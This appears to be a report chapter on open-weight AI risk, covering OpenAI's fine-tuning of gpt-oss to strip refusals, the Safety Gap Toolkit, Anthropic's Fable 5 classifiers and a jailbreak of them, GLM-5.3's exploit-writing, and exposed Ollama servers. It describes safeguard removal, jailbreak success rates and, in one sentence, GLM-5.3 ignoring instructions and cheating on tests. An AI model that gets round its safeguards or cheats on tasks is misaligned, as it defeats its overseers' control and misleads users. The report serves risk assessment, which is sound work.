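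The extra training did very little to improve the model's hacking ability. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the improvement was within the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

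OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either subject. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### Why data filtering had little effect

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and had roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving had weakened gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability trained without this reduction. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

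This result is evidence that halving the material does little, but it is weaker evidence about removing a whole subject. gpt-oss still learned from about half of the text in the reduced datasets, and o4-mini was a different model, not an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss. The result need not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering kept most of the targeted biology out of the models.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that, because halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it. They did not test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents as something that might have made their modified model more capable.

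### The safety gap and model size

OpenAI used its own training system and private tests, which other researchers cannot repeat. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published free software for a simpler version of the exercise. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, wanted to measure how much danger a model's safeguards conceal. The software tests a model, removes its safeguards and tests it again. It uses two measurements:

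effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice test also used in the TAR and *Deep Ignorance* studies. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

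The team tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful biology requests, but without safeguards they complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed their accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

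The safety gap therefore grew with model size in both families. If the smallest and largest Llama models each complied with 5% of requests before their safeguards were removed and 95% afterward, the gap would be about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one, because the large model can answer more of them correctly. With safeguards in place, both would score below 0.05. A developer who tested only the released versions could easily conclude that the large model was no more dangerous than the small one.

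The scores are a rough guide. The accuracy questions are harmless, and a model may be worse at answering dangerous ones, in which case the method overestimates the danger. A model that guessed every answer but never refused would still score 0.25. The toolkit measures only abilities that existing safeguards hide, whereas OpenAI also tried to add new ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

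### When one release justifies the next

OpenAI's question about advancing the frontier concerns marginal risk. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects hardly anybody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts this reasoning. The Chinese developer Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

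Every release raises the baseline for the next one, and this happened while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. SecureBio compared the modified gpt-oss with R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss now seemed to add less risk, although the model itself had not changed.

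gpt-oss later became part of the baseline itself. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a programming model with gpt-oss-120b and two other open-weight models. Meta's model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, while gpt-oss solved 11. Meta found similar or lower scores than those of the other models on most tests, and concluded that an open release was unlikely to add meaningful risk. Each such decision can be reasonable, but the small additions to risk still build up.

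Using hosted models as the baseline creates a similar problem, because they improve too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, one above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An open-weight model could be much more dangerous than o3 and still be much weaker than Astra.

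An open-weight model is riskier than an equally capable hosted one, because a host can watch for misuse and close accounts. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers should set a lower capability threshold for considering an open-weight model dangerous than for a hosted one.

Wallace and colleagues anticipated the problem of rising baselines. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small steps could take open models to High or Critical. OpenAI's decision included such a check, since the High level does not change when a competitor releases a model.

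But outsiders cannot verify that check without knowing the threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgment. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not tell METR what they were.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

A worst-case test depends on how capable the testers assume the attacker is. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

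The second assumption seems to depend more on skill than on money. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 graphics cards. If an attacker could rent the cards for $2 an hour each, the same training would cost about $4.2 million. That is within the imagined budget, but it leaves out failed experiments and staff.

METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with greater resources. It gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss for its own research and then publishes the result. The start-up might mean no harm, but others could build on its work. The test should therefore reflect the most capable person who might publish a modified version, rather than the average user.

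Meta assumed nearly the opposite when it tested its programming model. It expected that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning. That may be true of most malicious users, but they could download a model that an expert has fine-tuned. Meta acknowledges that fine-tuning tests would be more comprehensive and says it plans to include them in future.

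Differences like this make developers' safety claims hard to compare. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or apply them inconsistently. Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

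OpenAI can reasonably argue that it tested against a strong enough attacker. It used its own best training methods, which few outsiders could match, and assembling some of its data took more expertise than a novice would have. It also modified only gpt-oss and not the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger.

However, Wallace and colleagues had relatively little specialised data and used fairly simple tools, and they accept that they may have underestimated what the model could do. A failed attempt to make a model dangerous is weaker evidence than a successful one, because somebody else may find a better method.

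### The outside review

METR's review improved the tests, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones, and its main remaining concern was the lack of clear thresholds.

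One recommendation was to check the test on published laboratory procedures. An earlier version of that test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI rejected a suggestion to give the model more elaborate supporting software in every test because, based on partial experiments, it expected little benefit.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval before publishing it. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR says that it removed the reference and that its conclusions did not change.

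### Tools that arrive after the release

OpenAI's tests show what gpt-oss could do with the tools available in August 2025. Even if no one changes the weights, the software around them keeps improving. A better agent program could divide a long attack into manageable steps or keep track of what the model has already tried.

This matters particularly for hacking, because most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Better supporting software might correct some of these faults without retraining. Within weeks of the release, Raz and colleagues showed with PromptLock that an unmodified gpt-oss could already run parts of a ransomware attack.

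Wallace and colleagues looked for easy gains of this kind. Having the model answer biology questions many times and choosing the most common answer did not help. In cybersecurity, none of the extra methods they tried added more than four percentage points. These results make a sudden improvement from simple tricks less likely but cannot rule out one from tools that did not yet exist.

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's tools or agent abilities change significantly. Since OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss, it could use a bad result only to warn defenders and inform its next release. But as stronger open-weight models appear, attackers have less reason to choose gpt-oss, so the additional risk from its release probably shrinks even if the model becomes more useful.

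### Which developers test modified models

Before gpt-oss, there was little sign that developers tested versions of their models without safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues found no evidence of such testing in what Meta had published about Llama, Alibaba about Qwen 2.5, or DeepSeek about R1. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not publish its methods or results. Casper and colleagues reviewed models up to October 2025 and found such testing only for gpt-oss.

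At least one other developer has since reported testing modified models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, describes manual tests of every release candidate, both in its normal form and with its refusals removed. The tests of the modified versions covered weapons, other dual-use knowledge, disinformation and child sexual abuse. The team tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and used the results to help decide whether to release the models. It also gave a security company and two Swiss government bodies early access for their own evaluations.

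The Apertus tests covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's, but they were less demanding because they only measured what the model could already do once its refusals were removed. OpenAI also trained its model to become better at biology and hacking. A developer who skips that training could miss abilities that an attacker might add.

Chinese developers have begun to endorse this kind of testing. Tse and colleagues, who include staff at Z.ai, call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also recommend that developers consider other changes, such as merging the model with another or compressing it. Their framework only makes recommendations, however, and does not report such tests of Z.ai's own GLM models.

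*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also says that assessing the worst case requires malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to do this rigorously. Model size is one practical obstacle. On a machine with eight data-centre graphics cards, the Safety Gap Toolkit could remove safeguards from models with up to about 300 billion weights, roughly a tenth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

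## GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5: a downloadable model and a hosted one in 2026

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, none of the models it tried could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. A year later, the leading models could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic released one of these models, Claude Fable 5, as a hosted service in June 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of another, GLM-5.3, in August. Both companies thought their model's hacking ability called for special precautions, but only Anthropic could keep most of its precautions in place after release.

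### The filters on Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 is for general use and has strict safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models so that they can find and repair flaws in important software.

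Fable 5 relies heavily on external filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it stops Fable 5 from responding. The user gets a notice, and the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer whose harmless request sets off a classifier can still get an answer, though probably a worse one.

Many security tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic sorts them into four categories. An exploit is a working attack on a software flaw.

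| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
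| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, investigating a break-in | Allow |

A security firm that breaks into a client's network with permission does much the same work as a criminal. A classifier can't distinguish the two from the request alone, because they differ in who is doing the work and whether the owner has agreed. A host can check a customer's identity and give approved organisations a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

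Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Someone who finds a wording that gets slightly past the classifiers will then probably get help only with these requests and not with dangerous tasks. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

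Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to look for jailbreaks and study them. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this hurts its relations with customers. Anthropic doubts that any company can prevent all jailbreaks. It tries to make each one either unlock very little or take a lot of work to find, and relies on monitoring to catch the rest.

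### The order of 12 June

The US government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. It came from the Commerce Department, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and cited national security. It used export controls to make Anthropic immediately suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

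The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If so, the order cut off access to an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, examined Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

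On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, roughly 100 according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

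A letter to one company was enough to withdraw a model from users worldwide, and an improved filter then covered all of them. The same arrangement makes legitimate users dependent on decisions they cannot see or contest. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act on it. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily an attacker could discover it. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors.

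Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious then, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. By the same reasoning, the release of a capable open-weight model can make a jailbreak of Fable 5 less serious even though Fable 5 has not changed. The same rising baseline complicated OpenAI's decision about gpt-oss.

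### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that its hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It scored 21% on a test of exploit-building, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected organisations. At least for building attacks, it was therefore premature for SecureWorld to argue that GLM-5.2's release undercut the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models, on the grounds that those restrictions made sense only if they slowed down adversaries.

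GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap within two months. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Meanwhile, selected security partners could test it in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that Z.ai initially restricted the most sensitive functions to these partners and users whose identity it had verified. Z.ai published the weights before the end of August.

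*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai could not have made its restrictions last once it published the weights. The company acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

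A staged release can still help if partners use the time to repair software. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. But two weeks is very little time to repair flaws and get the updates to users. Anthropic's partners had nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In that time, they found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

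By early September, Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in the previous month and listed 37 quantized versions, which need less memory, and three fine-tuned ones. The number of people running the model is probably far smaller than the number of downloads. The model has 753 billion weights, so it would need about 450 gigabytes of memory at the same ratio of memory to weights as the Llama 3 example in Ollama's documentation. Copies without safeguards were circulating by the end of September, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026).

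### How much further training added

*GLM-5.3*, the Hugging Face page, says that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the shorter stage after a model's main training. Z.ai describes the hacking ability as emergent and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding flaws, so the ability was hardly an accident. Z.ai may have been surprised by how far the skill extended into building attacks, where it measured the largest gains.

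| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards an attack on a known flaw | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the Anthropic column in its table as Fable 5 with its fallback to the weaker model. Baptista and Chen attribute the same hacking scores to Mythos 5 in their Reuters report on the announcement. Mythos 5 seems more plausible, because Fable 5's classifiers should block a request to write an exploit. A comparison of the models the public can use would therefore set GLM-5.3 against a much more restricted model than the table suggests.

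When OpenAI tested gpt-oss by giving it extra training, the model's hacking ability barely improved, whereas Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores at building exploits. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, so its July results did not measure how much the same base model could learn. An attacker would have struggled to do what Z.ai did, because it took a large company's computing power and training methods. But the example supports the concern that someone else may manage to improve a model's hacking ability after its developer has tried and failed.

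### How well GLM-5.3 attacks software

ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for 16 achievements, from causing a crash to taking full control of what the program does, so a score of 54% does not mean that 54% of the attacks worked.

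CAISI ran ExploitBench with its own software before GLM-5.3 came out. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, close to Z.ai's figures of 24.4% and 40.0%, which is a reason to trust Z.ai's other results. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's test. Although the two set-ups differed, comparing that score with Z.ai's result for GLM-5.3 suggests that GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April.

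Anthropic's own test, published on 29 September, supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Le Fil IA reports that Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, also assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices for access to the model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if governments and customers come to distrust open weights, so its results need checking against other people's. Other evaluators' findings broadly agree with Anthropic's on the model's ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking on 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

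Building an exploit is only one part of an attack. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Counting a single success as completion is a generous standard, but it may be the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying.

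In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes this as cheating. An attacker might not mind, but a company using the model to examine its own systems would have to supervise it closely.

The most realistic test came from Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which studied the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser in the source code before it ships the new version. For about $1,000 in computing, GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to produce a web page that read files from the computer of anyone who visited it.

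GLM-5.3 turned patches into exploits for all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model needed no help after an initial instruction. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Epoch AI told Mozilla, which fixed the vulnerability in Firefox 159 on 27 October. An equivalent attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

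That failure probably differs from the $20.40 attack in Anthropic's test because the two tests started from different points. Tests like ExploitBench give the model software with a known flaw, while Epoch AI wanted a complete attack on a current browser, including a way past the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The $20.40 figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of attacking someone whose browser is up to date.

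### How well its safeguards work

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 clearly malicious requests. The model refused most of them and was moderately resistant to the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without stating a malicious purpose, even though each task could run to 300 exchanges. PromptLock's model behaved similarly when each request looked like ordinary work.

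Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's position as a competitor matters more for this result than for the exploit counts, because this result depends on which techniques the testers choose. Anthropic also knows its own defences best and has had the chance to train them against the attacks it knows about.

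Even a perfect result, however, would have offered limited reassurance about a self-hosted model. CAISI notes that its figures measure only what people can get by prompting, so they understate the risk from an operator who changes the weights. Fasano and colleagues criticise Z.ai for releasing the model without meaningful safeguards, but stronger refusals would probably have delayed a skilled attacker by only hours. Z.ai could have made a larger difference by withholding the weights for longer, or by reducing the model's hacking ability before release, as Moonshot tried with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

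### What happened after the release

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the warnings were exaggerated. On 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a collapse.

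Critics replied that few people had predicted a collapse. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. There was a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in the month between his two articles, which some people called "Black October", including some in the programming language PHP and in GitLab, a service that stores software projects.

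It is hard to draw conclusions about open-weight models from those disclosures, because defenders who search their own software with AI will also find more flaws. A rise in disclosures can therefore mean that the defence is working. Lambert points out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a web page that contains it. Practical obstacles like this may explain why a large improvement in exploit-writing has not yet produced an equally large increase in known harm.

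However, the absence of attributed attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators who recover an exploit usually can't tell which model wrote it, and a self-hosted model leaves no records with a provider. Before GLM-5.3's weights were public, researchers at Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported in August. The exploit_agent system that Google described in November worked backwards from security updates, much as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's experiment. But it was connected to both hosted and local models, so its discovery doesn't show how much open weights helped the attackers.

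### What defenders gain

Axios reported that Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate its recent breach, which involved OpenAI's models, after leading American models declined to help. Anthropic classes investigating a break-in as benign, but a filter with a wide safety margin can easily misclassify studying an attack as planning one. Defenders often have to act quickly, and appealing to a provider may take too long.

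Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* presents this as a question of fairness between attackers and defenders, because open models give ordinary defenders abilities that would otherwise belong to a few wealthy organisations. Hugging Face has a commercial interest because it hosts open models, but the roughly 100 organisations that regained Mythos 5 in June were a tiny share of those that need to protect themselves. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that keeping out malicious users may be part of the answer, but calls the current restrictions excessive and probably harmful to security in the long run.

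Some people who take the danger seriously also oppose restrictions. The security researcher Joshua Saxe considered GLM-5.2 a greater emergency than Mythos because criminals could use it privately to direct teams of hacking agents (Saxe, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*). Yet in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he wants companies to make the strongest hosted models widely available, while monitoring their use and responding quickly to abuse. He also wants American developers to release more open weights. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it.

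Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, where specialist teams watch for them. If he is right, strict filters on hosted models mostly inconvenience defenders. But most of the malware that researchers found in 2025 and 2026 called hosted models despite the risk of being caught, which suggests he is wrong. His argument may fit skilled groups better than the careless criminals Google and Anthropic caught.

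The patch gap is a harder problem for the view that equal access favours defenders. Mozilla had already found and fixed most of the flaws GLM-5.3 needed, but users were still vulnerable because the fixes had not reached them. A faster update would have helped those users more than a better model for Mozilla. Epoch AI therefore urges software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Lawfare advises governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer. It thinks tightening security in government and private systems will do more than guardrails and export bans.

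### Whether to restrict open weights

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. Axios reported the same month that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate such models. Lambert had argued against a ban in June, a week after the order against Fable 5. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared that the government would restrict open models next, perhaps unintentionally, and lose the security and economic benefits of technology that anyone can inspect and build on.

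A US ban could stop American companies from publishing or hosting model weights, but Z.ai could still publish them in China. The ban might also leave American defenders more dependent on Chinese models for work that hosted models refuse to do, as Hugging Face was after its breach.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests deciding when to act on a danger by whether it would give useful warning. Society has to prepare in advance for dangers that would not, and the essay puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in this group. Criminal hacking, by contrast, already harms people every day. If open-weight models made it much worse, the damage would run to billions of dollars, but it would be visible and governments could respond then.

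The argument is persuasive about ordinary crime but less so about the response, because governments' options by then would depend on how the developer had released the model. They could order a host to withdraw a model like Fable 5, as the Commerce Department did in June. With a model like GLM-5.3, they could restrict later releases and help people repair their software, but attackers would keep the copies they had.

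## Hugging Face and exposed Ollama servers: what can be seen and stopped after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can count the downloads, but it usually cannot see who runs the model or what they use it for. Outsiders can still learn something from servers that operators leave open to the internet, and can also put pressure on the model hubs most people download from.

### How researchers found open servers

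By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an operator can open it to other machines by changing one setting. Strangers can then use the model too, unless a firewall or other barrier blocks them.

The security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, searched for exposed Ollama servers with Censys, a company that maps the internet by scanning it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports that they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

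A scanner of this kind sends each internet address a short request that Ollama answers in a recognisable way. If a server answers, the scanner records which models it offers and what they can do. The scans recorded 7.23 million sightings, so the researchers could see which servers stayed online. About 36% of the servers appeared only once, while roughly 23,000 accounted for about three quarters of all sightings.

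Nearly half of the servers offered models that can call tools, such as software that runs code or fetches files. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk when anyone can access the server. But the tool-calling label describes what the model supports, so it does not prove that the operator has connected any tools.

At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, ran models with standard "uncensored" instructions to ignore their safeguards. But the scan could read only the instructions that were exposed. It would also miss models whose weights had been changed to remove refusals, because they don't need such instructions.

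Even if the owner of an open server has no bad intentions, an attacker can use it to write spam or phishing emails without opening an account, and the owner pays for the electricity. If the server can also connect to other sites, the attacker's traffic may appear to come from an ordinary household.

### What a scan cannot show

Honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers, can inflate counts of exposed Ollama servers. In September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 machines in a single day's data. More than half were on Amazon's network, and many of those looked like honeypots. Over 70% of the Amazon machines offered 49 or more services, whereas none of those at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. Excluding machines with more than 45 services left about 10,600.

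Censys then prompted the models on each of these servers for their purpose and their instructions. Only about 1,500 servers returned a response to either prompt, so a stranger may not be able to readily use a server that appears in a scan.

The total of 175,108 covers more than nine months, so the number of servers online on any one day was probably much lower. Home internet addresses can also change, so the total may include the same computer several times. It may also include decoys, since SentinelLABS does not mention filtering them out.

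The scans reveal even less about private machines. They miss every copy of Ollama on its default setting, every server behind a firewall and every model that runs on other software. They also don't record what people ask the models. Someone planning a crime has good reason to keep their server closed, so the open ones probably overrepresent careless operators. The 0.1% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many private operators have switched off safeguards.

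The survey is more useful as evidence of what ordinary operators run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 were the three most common model families by all of the researchers' counts. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights. In the Censys data, about 87% of running models took up 10 gigabytes or less. So most of these servers were running models far smaller than GLM-5.3 or the other leading open-weight models.

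### Why nobody can switch them all off

If an open server is in a data centre, the company that rents it out can disconnect it. Large cloud companies hosted 32% of the servers in the survey. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where an internet provider supplies the connection but does not control the computer. The provider may know which customer has the address, but a security team that finds the server usually doesn't, and has no contract or legal authority to make the owner act. The researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

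Campaigners against Kiwi Farms could identify the companies that kept the forum online, but the Ollama servers were spread over 4,032 separately run networks, with no company common to all of them. SentinelLABS points out that a few developers make most of the models these servers run. Outsiders may therefore have more influence over what developers release and what model hubs carry than over the servers.

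### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face is the best-known model hub. Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) wrote that more than 18 million people used the hub to share over 3 million models, and promised that it would remain open to models from every developer.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It also bans sexual content made without the subject's explicit consent. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the terms, the company can remove or disable content and suspend or close accounts. Users can complain about its decisions. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also describes milder measures, such as making a model less visible or asking the uploader to make it private or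 control who can download it.

Hugging Face relies partly on users to report problems, and each report about a model opens a public discussion. Casper and colleagues note that the site hosts so many models that it struggles to find all those that break its rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in violation of Hugging Face's policy.

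Models without refusals are harder to judge. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). "Abliterated" means someone has suppressed the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals. Heretic is a tool that does this.

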